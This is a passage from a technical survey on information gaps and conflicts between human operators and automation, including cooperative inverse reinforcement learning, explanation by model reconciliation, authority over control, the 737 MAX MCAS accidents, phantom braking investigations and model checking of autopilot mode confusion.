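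They prove that when bounded knowledge is sound, the operator also knows everything in it under the stricter definition. Therefore, if a dangerous state gives the operator exactly the same information as an acceptable one, no set of correct deductions can distinguish them. Training cannot solve this problem, so the designer has to give the operator more information.

Moses and Shamo apply this result to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator had corrected the treatment data so quickly that the machine did not register the change. The screen showed the new values, just as it did after a successful correction, so the operator could not have known that the machine was using the old ones. Moses and Shamo propose indicating whether the machine has processed the edited data, and prove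 that this makes the operator's knowledge adequate in their model. The proof assumes that the operator notices every display, reads it correctly and draws the conclusions instantly. They did not test the change with operators.

### A game in which only the human knows the goal

Epistemic logic describes what each side knows, but not which action is worth taking as a result. Game theory adds actions and payoffs, and in a game with private information, at least one player knows something relevant that another does not. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define such a game for a human $H$ and a robot $R$. Both see the state $s$ and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which represents what the human wants and which only the human knows. The robot begins with a prior over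 $\theta$. The best pair of policies, $\pi^H$ and $\pi^R$, maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a demonstrator does the task as well as possible, as if nobody were watching. In the cooperative game, the human also benefits from what the robot does later, so doing the task slightly worse can be better overall if it teaches the robot more.

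Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a human and a robot making paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and each staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each item is worth 1. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then infer that $\theta$ is below 0.5, use the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the items they make themselves but gains 4.1 from what the robot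 makes.

Making two staples leads to a total of $92(1-\theta)$ and making one of each leads to 51, so teaching gives a higher total when $\theta$ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, it stops helping above 51/92, or about 0.55. Outside this range, the ordinary demonstration leads the robot to the right choice. Teaching therefore has a large benefit in only a few cases in this example, and averaged over all values of $\theta$, it raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3.

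A robot that only watches can miss much more in a longer task. Someone who makes coffee efficiently does not show where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. A robot that takes part can ask, or try making coffee with guidance. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) shows that a robot can learn the shared reward efficiently when its own behaviour significantly affects what happens next.

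Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. A simulated human steered for the first half, then the robot took over. In one example, the ordinary demonstration went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, while the teaching demonstration visited both valuable areas. Teaching demonstrations led to significantly better results on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost by misjudging the preferences. The robot did best when it expected the human to be fairly reliable but not perfect. If it expects perfection, many sets of preferences predict the same route, so the human cannot signal which set is right.

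These demonstrations were computed, and real people may not teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) shows that in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that takes a teaching human's actions literally does better than one that expects teaching from a human who is not teaching. An unsure designer should therefore lean towards the literal robot. The theory also assumes that human and robot can agree on their policies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say is infeasible in practice.

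In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, both players see the whole state, so the model can represent one side knowing more about the goal but not one side knowing more about the pothole. When the automation has the private information, the sender–receiver game defined in *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (2024) fits more closely. The sender learns the state and sends a message, such as an autopilot's mode display, and the receiver chooses the action.

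### Displaying and explaining

The most direct remedy is for the automation to show or explain the information the operator lacks. But the message takes attention, and the operator may miss or misread it. An explanation should therefore be short, and keeping it short requires an estimate of what the operator already knows.

Chakraborti and colleagues call their approach model reconciliation. The robot has a model $M^R$ of the task, including what each action requires and causes, and the person has a different model, $M^H$. With $C(\pi, M)$ for the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$ and $C^*_M$ for the lowest cost possible in that model, the robot's plan $\pi^*$ needs explaining when

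$$C(\pi^*, M^R) = C^*_{M^R} \quad \text{but} \quad C(\pi^*, M^H) > C^*_{M^H}.$$

The plan is the best one in the robot's model but not in the person's model, $M^H$. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections to $M^H$ that makes the plan the best one there too.

To move a block, the Fetch robot picks it up, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. The person expects only three steps, without the tuck. To explain the extra step, the robot only needs to tell the person that moving requires a tucked arm. It can leave out that tucking also lowers its torso. The robot could instead skip the tuck, as the person expects, and explain nothing, but it might then fall over.

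Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method on standard planning problems after randomly deleting facts from the person's model. In block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, the shortest explanation contained two or three facts. In delivery problems with five differences, it contained four or all five. Finding the shortest explanation can be slow. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

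The tests involved no people, and they assumed that the robot knows the person's model exactly and that the person can plan as well as the robot. In practice, the robot would have to infer that model, $M^H$, and a wrong inference might lead it to omit the fact the person needed from its explanation. There may also be several shortest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value them differently even when they are formally equivalent.

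### Asking

Either side can also learn what the other knows by asking. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the person asks why the plan does one thing rather than another, and the planner turns the question into an extra constraint. If someone asks why the Fetch robot does not move without tucking in its arm, the planner can search for a plan that leaves the arm untucked and find that none exists. The robot then needs no prior model of what the person believes, but the person has to notice something odd and have time to ask about it.

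Questions from the automation burden the operator. In the earlier robot-arm example, the penalty is 1 for heading for the wrong object and 0.3 for moving between the two. If the two goals are equally likely, a question that always produces the right answer reduces the expected penalty by 0.3. After one left input, the belief in object A is 0.73 and the reduction is 0.27. After three left inputs, it is only 0.05. The robot should therefore ask early or not at all, and only if the penalty for interrupting the operator is smaller than the reduction. In the pothole example, there is no time to ask the driver.

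Comparing how a system acts with and without the missing fact can also show whether a whole class of information is worth pursuing. In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) simulated freeway lane changes using a planner that knew every other driver's hidden characteristics and one that assumed all drivers were alike. They found a significant gap in performance, which is the most that any method of learning about the drivers could gain.

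Asking the driver questions also changes what the automation observes afterwards. Feng (2026) argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that when a vehicle asks for clarification, explains a manoeuvre or prepares the driver to take over, it partly shapes the behaviour it uses to infer the driver's state. Findings about attention and takeovers in vehicles that do none of these things may therefore not apply to vehicles that do.

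### Acting so as to learn

A machine can also choose an action because of what the person's reaction will reveal. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, studied an automated car that has to find out whether the driver of another car is attentive. It can nudge into the other driver's lane, brake slightly in front of them or inch into an intersection. The car scores each possible action by how much it is likely to reduce the entropy $H$ of its belief $b$ about the driver, plus a weighted reward for driving well:

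$$r = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If the automated car stays in its lane, an attentive driver slows down 10% of the time and a distracted one 5% of the time. Observing whether the driver slows down then reduces the entropy of the car's estimate of the driver's state by an average of only 0.007 bits. If the car nudges towards the other lane, an attentive driver slows down 80% of the time and a distracted one 20%, and the average reduction is 0.28 bits, about 40 times as much.

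Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes paying attention to the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. An autonomous car estimated their attentiveness either by probing them or by observing whatever they did while it avoided collisions. Probing produced significantly more accurate estimates, with a higher probability of attentiveness for attentive drivers and a lower one for distracted drivers. When the driver was distracted, the autonomous car moved back into its lane, braked less or backed out of the intersection, because its reward included avoiding collisions. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) also reports an advantage over passive learning, but only in simulation.

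Probing can be unsafe, since the other driver's reaction is most informative when they have a reason to react. It may also change the driver's characteristics, which both studies assume stay fixed. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that a defensive driver might become aggressive when probed. They did not test whether people would accept being probed.

The drivers in these experiments were in other cars, but Sadigh and colleagues suggest that a robot arm could probe its own operator by deliberately committing to one goal and watching for a reaction. Javdani and colleagues thought such probing was unnecessary for their arm. It may be more useful when the person would otherwise reveal almost nothing, as when a driver supervises an automated car with their hands off the wheel.

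### How much information is enough

The autopilot example suggests a minimum that the pilot needs to know. The pilot must be able to distinguish capture from climb because they require different actions, but does not need to know the exact curve the autopilot will follow. *What to tell when?* (Rakow, Hajnorouzi and Bairy, 2023) similarly defines relevant information as the minimum a person needs to achieve their goal. That minimum depends on the situation. If a car brakes for a deer, there is hardly time to explain. If it slows on a bumpy road that the driver takes to work every day, the driver already knows why. The level of detail in the explanation matters most when the car slows for a carnival procession while excited children distract the driver.

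Because operators have limited attention, adding information to a display can make them less likely to choose the right action. The strict definition of knowledge does not account for this. Under that definition, an extra display can only help the operator distinguish more states, so the operator's knowledge of the machine can only grow. But suppose a pilot has time to read four randomly chosen items on a display, and only the mode determines the right action. The pilot reads the mode 80% of the time if the display has five items, but only 20% of the time if it has twenty. If a pilot who misses the mode guesses correctly half the time, the chance of the right action falls from 90% to 60%, even though every added item is true. Making the mode more conspicuous would reduce the loss, but a designer cannot make everything conspicuous. Moses and Shamo therefore warn against adding a display element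 for every fact the operator needs.

A true fact can also mislead someone who lacks another one. If a person who knows that the Fetch must tuck in its arm then learns that it must also lower its torso, they will expect an extra step unless they know that tucking in the arm lowers the torso too. The robot's correct plan will look wrong to them again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second type of explanation that stays valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. For the Fetch, it consists of two facts: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking in the arm lowers it. In the block-stacking problems, such explanations contained three to five facts, still fewer than ten.

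Disclosure is riskier when the two sides want different things. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player always picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other player reveals information that changes which move that is, raising their own payoff from 2 to 3. A similar problem could arise if a manufacturer designed a car's messages to serve the company's interests.

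The amount of information is also linked to the amount of control. When a lane-keeping system pushes on the wheel, it also warns the driver. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and colleagues, in *What Level of Power Should We Give an Automation?*, point out that too much force may prevent an evasive manoeuvre and that in a strong wind the driver may not notice a weak push. They propose finding a suitable level by treating the design as a game in which the automation chooses its own actions but cannot control the moves of the driver or the environment. An algorithm searches for a strategy that keeps the car out of unsafe states however the modelled driver reacts. If there is none, the designer changes the actions available to the automation and tries again.

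Rakow and colleagues propose a similar game for messages, in which the modelled driver accepts less information when tired. Both proposals would learn the driver model from cognitive architectures, which are programs that simulate perception, memory and decision-making. Neither reports results. A strategy that wins against the driver model may fail with a real driver. In the game for messages, the system has beliefs about what the driver believes, but the driver has none about what the system believes. The model therefore leaves out a driver who thinks the car has detected the cyclist and so does not brake.

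## What counts as a conflict and how one arises

A conflict requires the operator and the automation to act, or be set to act, in ways that cannot both succeed. A gap in information can therefore do harm without causing a conflict. If a driver expects the car to brake for a cyclist while the car is set to leave braking to the driver, the cyclist may be hit, even though driver and car share the goal of avoiding the cyclist and neither acts against the other. Other definitions differ on how early a designer would count a disagreement as a conflict and which disagreements would never count.

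### Actions that lead to different states

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?*, treat the operator and the automation as two agents acting on one physical system. Their actions are incoherent if one tends to take the system to a state $S_a$ and the other to a different state $S_b$, though each agent may be following a sensible plan. Incoherent actions become a conflict only when they or their consequences matter, for instance for safety or mission success. If a driver turns up the fan while the climate control turns it down, the actions are incoherent but probably not a conflict in this sense.

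Pizziol and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict and illustrate them with two agents flying one aircraft:

| Kind | What clashes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | The goals contradict each other | At 4,000 feet, one agent wants to climb to 6,000 feet and the other to descend to 2,000 |
| Physical | Independent goals need the same limited resource | One agent wants a fast climb and the other a tight turn, but the engines lack the thrust for both |
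| Epistemic | The goals agree but the information differs | Both want to be at 5,000 feet, but one estimates the current altitude at 6,000 feet and the other at 4,000 |

Resolving a logical conflict requires a compromise between the goals, and resolving a physical conflict requires a way to share the resource. In the epistemic example, a correct altitude reading would resolve the conflict, because both agents would then move the same way.

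The kind of conflict can depend on how one describes the goals. In the epistemic example, one agent is trying to descend and the other to climb, so an observer who saw only their control inputs could easily take the conflict for a logical one. In the pothole example, the conflict is epistemic if the lane-keeping system's goal is to keep the car safe, because detecting the hole would end it. If the system's only goal is to hold the middle of the lane, the conflict is logical and would continue even if the system detected the hole.

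Tessier and Dehais define conflict by goals alone. A conflict exists as soon as a goal held by one agent prevents the other from reaching one of its own, even if the agents are not both acting yet. A driver who plans to swerve is already in conflict with a lane-keeping system that would block the swerve. This makes the definition useful for predicting conflicts, but the designer has to know the goals to apply it.

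### Differences in observation

Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, defines conflict much more broadly, as a difference in how the operator and the automation observe, interpret or act on one or more variables. The paper deals mainly with process plants and uses "AI" for any automated system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator, which would include a simple level controller on a tank.

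Suppose such a controller's sensor measures the liquid level at 5.2 metres, while the operator reads 4.0 metres on the tank's gauge. The target is 4.6 metres. For Wen, the two readings are already an observation conflict. The controller then classes the tank as too full and the operator judges it too empty, which is an interpretation conflict. When the controller opens the drain and the operator opens the inlet, they have an action conflict. For Pizziol and colleagues, the conflict begins only when the valves are opened, and it is epistemic because the controller and the operator have the same target level.

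Wen considers this order, from observation to interpretation to action, typical but not universal. The two sides can also interpret the same observation differently, or one side can start an action conflict directly. Their actions affect what they observe next, so one disagreement can lead to another.

The broader definition gives operators more time to respond. An operator who learns about the gap of 1.2 metres can check the sensor before anyone opens a valve. But two instruments seldom agree exactly, so a plant that treated every difference as a conflict would have conflicts constantly. Differences in action can also be harmless. If a driver relaxes their grip because lane-keeping is steering well, the driver's command is close to zero and the automation's is not. Wen's definition counts this as a difference in action, though the driver and the automation are cooperating.

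Wen names sensor faults, cyberattacks, human errors and sabotage as common causes of conflict, but a conflict can arise without any of them. In the pothole example, the camera detects lane markings as intended, the software follows its rules and the driver steers sensibly, yet the driver and the software turn the wheel in opposite directions.

### Authority over a resource

Whether a disagreement becomes a struggle depends on how much authority each side has over the other. For a resource such as the control of an aircraft's pitch, Tessier and Dehais distinguish three increasing degrees of authority that an agent X can have with respect to an agent Y:

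- With access, X can use the resource to achieve a goal.
- With pre-emptability, X can take the resource as soon as X needs it, even if Y is controlling it.
- With a control guarantee, Y cannot take the resource back by pre-emption once X controls it.

When one agent gains authority over a resource, the other loses some. If X obtains a control guarantee, Y loses pre-emptability, and X can prevent Y from using the resource even when X is not using it. Authority is also relative, since X may be able to pre-empt Y but not a third agent. On an unmanned helicopter that Pizziol and colleagues studied at Onera, the French aerospace laboratory, a safety pilot could cut off the automation with a switch and fly manually for as long as he wanted, which gave him both pre-emptability and a control guarantee over the automation. The software could not detect the switch's position, so authority could change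 without the software registering it.

Two agents can have equal authority over a resource in two ways. If both have only access, each must wait for the other to release the resource. Tessier and Dehais call this a cooperation context. If both have pre-emptability, each can take the resource from the other indefinitely. They call this competition and warn that it makes the system inefficient or even dangerous.

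In an example with invented figures, the automation moves an aircraft's trim two units nose-down whenever a sensor indicates that the nose is too high. The pilot moves it back two units, but the sensor reading stays the same, so the automation acts again, and nothing in the authority relation ends the cycle. If the pilot recovers only 1.5 units each time, the trim drifts half a unit nose-down per cycle, and the fifth intervention takes it to four units. If the aircraft is uncontrollable at that point, the automation has prevailed over the pilot's inputs without ever having more formal authority than the pilot.

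Tessier and Dehais treat every authority relation except mutual access as a potential conflict. But mutual access can also lead to conflict by their own definition, because an agent that never releases a resource prevents the other from achieving its goal, just as an agent that takes it by force does.

Authority can change according to a plan or unexpectedly. Operators may take over because they detect a failure or for reasons of their own. The automation may take over because the operator's action would breach a limit or because the communication link is failing. Sometimes nobody has authority, as when an autopilot disconnects and the crew does not notice. Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle in which an unexpected change leaves the operator misunderstanding the situation, which leads to an authority conflict. The conflict then absorbs the operator's attention, which makes the misunderstanding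 worse.

### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on both a faulty sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

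MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle helps to raise or lower the nose. Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was pointing too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

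The chain of events began with a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor. Technicians had replaced the Lion Air aircraft's left sensor the day before the accident, and the installation left it with an undetected error of 21 degrees, as Keneally (2019) reports in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*. The aircraft's previous flight had similar problems, but nobody corrected them because the crew's entry in the defect record was incomplete, according to a summary of the *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor failed immediately after take-off, according to the country's transport minister, Dagmawit Moges, in Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 Max* (2022).

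The wrong reading is an observation conflict by Wen's definition as soon as the crew has a better estimate of the angle. Pizziol and colleagues still class it as only a fault inside the machine, because nobody has acted on it yet.

The next link in the chain was the crew's lack of information. The summary of KNKT's report describes MCAS as an undisclosed system whose only source of data was the faulty sensor. The software therefore treated the aircraft as close to a stall, while the Lion Air crew had no information about a function that would lower the nose for that reason. This asymmetry about the automation's logic made a conflict more likely and harder to understand, but it was not itself an incoherent action.

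The description fits the Ethiopian flight less well. Early in the Lion Air inquiry, investigators had found that one falsely high reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. Whether the function was secret is a separate question from what the Ethiopian crew had learned from this finding and whether their training had prepared them to use it.

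In Pizziol and colleagues' sense, the conflict began when MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down while the crew was trying to climb. It was epistemic because avoiding a stall and avoiding the ground are compatible goals, and a correct angle-of-attack reading would not have triggered MCAS. The conflict also became physical when MCAS activated repeatedly and the pilots and software competed for control of the aircraft's pitch. A pilot can pull back on the control column, which moves the elevators at the rear of the stabiliser, or move the stabiliser itself back with the trim controls. But MCAS could lower the nose again as long as the false reading persisted. This closely resembles the cycle in which each agent can pre-empt the other.

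Boeing later announced changes that address each link:

| Link in the chain | Pizziol and colleagues' scheme | Wen's scheme | Boeing's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives a falsely high angle | Fault, no conflict yet | Observation conflict | MCAS activates only if both sensors agree |
| The Lion Air crew has no information about MCAS | Source of an epistemic conflict | Leads to an interpretation conflict | Updated manuals and training |
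| MCAS lowers the nose repeatedly | Epistemic conflict | Action conflict | MCAS activates only once in response to a false angle |
| Pilots and MCAS compete for control of pitch | Physical conflict | Action conflict | Pilots can always override MCAS with the control column |

The last two changes shift authority from MCAS to the pilots. MCAS can no longer repeatedly take back control after a false reading, and its input is limited so that the pilots can counter it. The comparison between sensors addresses faulty observations, though it would not detect an error if both sensors had the same one.

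Investigators disagreed about how much the Ethiopian crew could still have done. The Ethiopian investigators named repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS as the probable cause and called its activation unrecoverable, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) disputed that MCAS alone had made the aircraft unrecoverable. It considered the crew's response, their management of engine thrust and the airline's training critical contributing factors, as AVweb reports in *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. French investigators also criticised the Ethiopian report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

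Creedy reports that the Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash found a combination of design and certification shortcomings, maintenance problems and pilot errors. The classification of conflicts separates the formal right to override a system from the practical ability to do so. Pilots who do not recognise what is moving the stabiliser may have a means of stopping it but not use it in time. The classification cannot determine how much weight each of the factors the investigators found deserves.

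### Putting a number on a conflict

Wen proposes measuring conflicts so that an organisation can grade the risk and decide when to change its strategy. The automation's observation $x_A$ and the operator's observation $x_H$ each consist of the normal value $x_N$ plus any errors:

$$x_A = x_N + f_S + f_C, \qquad x_H = x_N + f_H + f_I$$

Here $f_S$ is a sensor fault, $f_C$ a cyberattack, $f_H$ a human error and $f_I$ sabotage. The normal value cancels when one subtracts the two observations:

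$$x_A - x_H = f_S + f_C - f_H - f_I$$

The distance $d$ is the absolute value of this difference. With several variables, Wen squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root, and does the same for actions. For interpretations, the distance is the cross-entropy between the probabilities that the two sides assign to each possible interpretation. Severity and risk are then

$$S = e^{d} - 1, \qquad R = P \times S,$$

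where $P$ is the probability of a conflict.

In the tank example, $d$ is 1.2 metres, so the severity is $e^{1.2} - 1$, or about 2.3. If the same gap is measured in centimetres, $d$ is 120 and the severity is about $1.3 \times 10^{52}$. In kilometres, the severity is about 0.0012. The formula therefore needs a specified unit to give a meaningful severity. Dividing the gap by a reference distance would solve this problem. With a reference of 3 metres, $d$ is 0.4 and the severity is about 0.49 in any unit.

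Combining variables causes the same difficulty, because the result depends on the units. If the human and the automation disagree by 1.2 metres about the level and 3 bar about the pressure, the combined distance is 3.2. With pressure in kilopascals, the pressure gap becomes 300 and the level gap hardly affects the result. Even with consistent units, the severity depends only on the size of the disagreement, so a gap of 1.2 metres scores the same for a half-empty water tank as for a nearly full tank of acid.

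The probability formula has a more basic fault. For distances below a maximum $d_{max}$, the paper prints it as

$$P = \mathrm{BETA.INV}(P, \alpha, \beta).$$

BETA.INV is a spreadsheet function that takes a probability and returns the matching value of a beta distribution with shape parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The equation has $P$ on both sides and does not include the distance $d$. When $\alpha = \beta = 2$, it holds for $P = 0$, $P = 0.5$ and $P = 1$ at any distance, and when $\alpha = \beta = 1$, it holds for every probability.

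Wen may have meant the function to take $d/d_{max}$ as its input. A gap of 1.2 metres with a maximum of 3 metres would then give a probability of about 0.43 for $\alpha = \beta = 2$. The designer would still need data to choose those parameters. The meaning of the probability is also unclear, because Wen's definition already counts any difference in observation as a conflict. It would make more sense as the probability that the difference leads to opposed actions.

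The distance between interpretations, measured as cross-entropy, can be above zero even when the two sides agree. If operator and automation both assign a leak a probability of 50%, their cross-entropy is 0.69 in natural units. Subtracting the entropy of one side's opinion would correct this and give a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Measuring the operator's opinion is harder. Wen acknowledges that human decision-making remains a black box and that it is debatable whether a single process variable can express observations, interpretations and actions.

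Equal errors by the operator and the automation cancel out in the distance between them. Suppose a tank's true level is 5.0 metres, but a faulty sensor reads 3.8 and the operator relies on that sensor's display. Because the reading is too low, both keep filling the tank until it overflows. The distance stays zero, so the severity and the risk are zero too. Wen's equations include the sensor fault only in the automation's observation, which assumes that the operator has an independent source.

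Zero is a reasonable score for disagreement in this case, but treating it as a measure of safety would be dangerous. A 737 MAX crew that believed the false angle-of-attack reading might have pushed the nose down along with MCAS, which would have removed the conflict and made the situation worse.

### How often pilots are surprised

Accidents are weak evidence of how common milder problems are. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, analysed questionnaires from 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" The pilots' median flying experience was 7,500 hours.

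Based on the survey, each pilot has about three automation surprises a year, or roughly one in every 112 flights at the median of 28 flights a month. In 90% of cases, the surprise did not lead to an undesired aircraft state, and only one pilot reported damage. De Boer and Dekker estimate that about once every three years, each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report.

These figures are not counts of conflicts. One pilot described an aircraft that could turn back towards the start of an approach after the crew reprogrammed it. The pilot understood the reason but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. If the pilot and the autopilot never act against each other, this is a surprise without a conflict in Pizziol and colleagues' sense. A conflict can also occur without surprise, for example when a lane-keeping system resists a swerve and the driver, who knows the system well, expected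 it to.

De Boer and Dekker used the answers to compare two explanations of surprise. Parasuraman and Manzey emphasise complacency, in which people trust the automation too much and stop checking it. Rankin, Woltjer and Fields emphasise how crews try to fit what they observe into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the second explanation fitted better. Of the pilots who reported a surprise, 59% said it had not changed their trust in the automation. Some 89% had noticed the problem themselves, 7% learned of it from an alerting system and 5% from the other pilot.

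The percentages are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear, because pilots could only report surprises that somebody had discovered. The survey would therefore miss cases where a complacent pilot never noticed a wrong mode, which are among those that best fit the complacency explanation.

The causes are also open to interpretation. Pilots blamed a system malfunction for 63% of the surprises, but De Boer and Dekker interpret this as a lack of understanding, because aircraft systems are very reliable. They did not check the individual events against aircraft records. Pilots cited excessive trust in 38 of the 180 events, or 21%. The paper's figure of 12% is the share of all 315 causes that pilots named. Pilots may be reluctant to describe themselves as complacent.

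### Unexpected braking in cars

Wen cites "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, as an example of conflict between a person and a machine. The driver sees a clear road and wants to keep going. This usually fits Pizziol and colleagues' epistemic kind of conflict, because each action would make sense if the information behind it were right.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated such braking in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case on 29 June 2026, concerns braking while adaptive cruise control or a more extensive driver-assistance system was active. It excludes automatic emergency braking, which works separately. The agency received 1,182 complaints directly. Adding Tesla's own records and removing duplicates brought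 the total to about 25,900, or 37 for every 1,000 cars.

Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, which ranges from moderate slowing to near-emergency braking. Many described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, the drivers used their pre-emptability over the car's speed.

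NHTSA identified no crashes and closed the case without requiring action from Tesla, citing a low demonstrated hazard. It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect. Drivers need time to override the car, and a vehicle following closely might leave them very little. In these cases, NHTSA found that the distance to the following vehicle had not shrunk enough to cause a collision.

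Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce unexpected braking. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the closing date. The decline is consistent with a successful correction, but complaints are a poor measure of how often the braking happens. NHTSA observed that complaints rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and media reports. Owners may also stop complaining once they get used to the problem. The official initial counts also differ, with 354 complaints in NHTSA's opening notice, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), and 314 for the same date in the closing document.

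Honda's automatic emergency braking can intervene while the driver is controlling the car's speed. Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles* reports that 2.99 million cars are under investigation. When NHTSA expanded the investigation in 2024, it had 1,294 consumer complaints. Reports from all sources included 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related to the alleged defect. A separate investigation, described in NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, covers about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport cars, with 475 reports, three alleged crashes and eight injuries.

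The Tesla and Honda figures show that similar conflicts can have different consequences. They do not show which system brakes unnecessarily more often, because the vehicles, functions and reporting periods differ. The Honda cases also raise the same question as the pilots' reports of malfunctions. Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the braking system and its limitations, while many customers complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. If the system brakes as designed but the driver cannot tell why, the manufacturer may find no fault, but the driver will still experience a conflict.

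## Finding possible conflicts in a design before it is used

Drivers discovered the unexpected braking while driving Tesla and Honda cars on the road. A designer would rather find such conflicts while the automation is still a specification and easy to change. Test pilots and test drivers can try a prototype, but only in a small fraction of the situations it will encounter. Formal methods analyse a mathematical description of a system, so a computer can check every sequence of events the description allows. Researchers have analysed the same airliner autopilot incident with two of these methods, one using state machines and the other Petri nets.

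### "Oops, it didn't arm"

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses one of five cases from that study in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude.

The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. One mode holds a set vertical speed, another holds a set airspeed and a third holds the current altitude. A separate setting, altitude capture, limits the climb to a target altitude when it is armed. Close to that altitude, the autopilot automatically switches to a fourth pitch mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. It also disarms altitude capture, because the new mode will complete the levelling-off. But if the pilot then selects another pitch mode, the levelling-off ends and altitude capture is no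 longer armed to limit the climb.

The crew had clearance to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set the target altitude, which armed altitude capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the airspeed button. Three seconds later the autopilot entered the levelling-off mode, and the display window that had shown capture as armed went blank. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet and he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

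His diagnosis was wrong. Altitude capture had armed, and he had unknowingly cancelled the levelling-off. The display changed, but nobody can read a display and reconsider an action in a tenth of a second.

### Comparing the autopilot with a mental model

Rushby's method assumes that operators use a simplified mental model of the machine to predict what it will do. An analyst writes both the machine and this mental model as state machines. A model checker, the kind of program Shaikh and Krishnan used for their convoys, can then run both on the same events and search for a sequence after which they no longer match.

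A plausible mental model for the MD-88 has two principles. The pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and capture controls whether the climb has a limit. Once armed, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target or the pilot disarms it. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, draw this model with three states: altitude hold, capture active and capture not active. The autopilot has four states, and the model combines two of them, armed capture and the levelling-off mode, as "capture active". A good mental model leaves out details that the operator doesn't need, so this difference causes trouble only if some sequence of events makes the pilot's prediction wrong.

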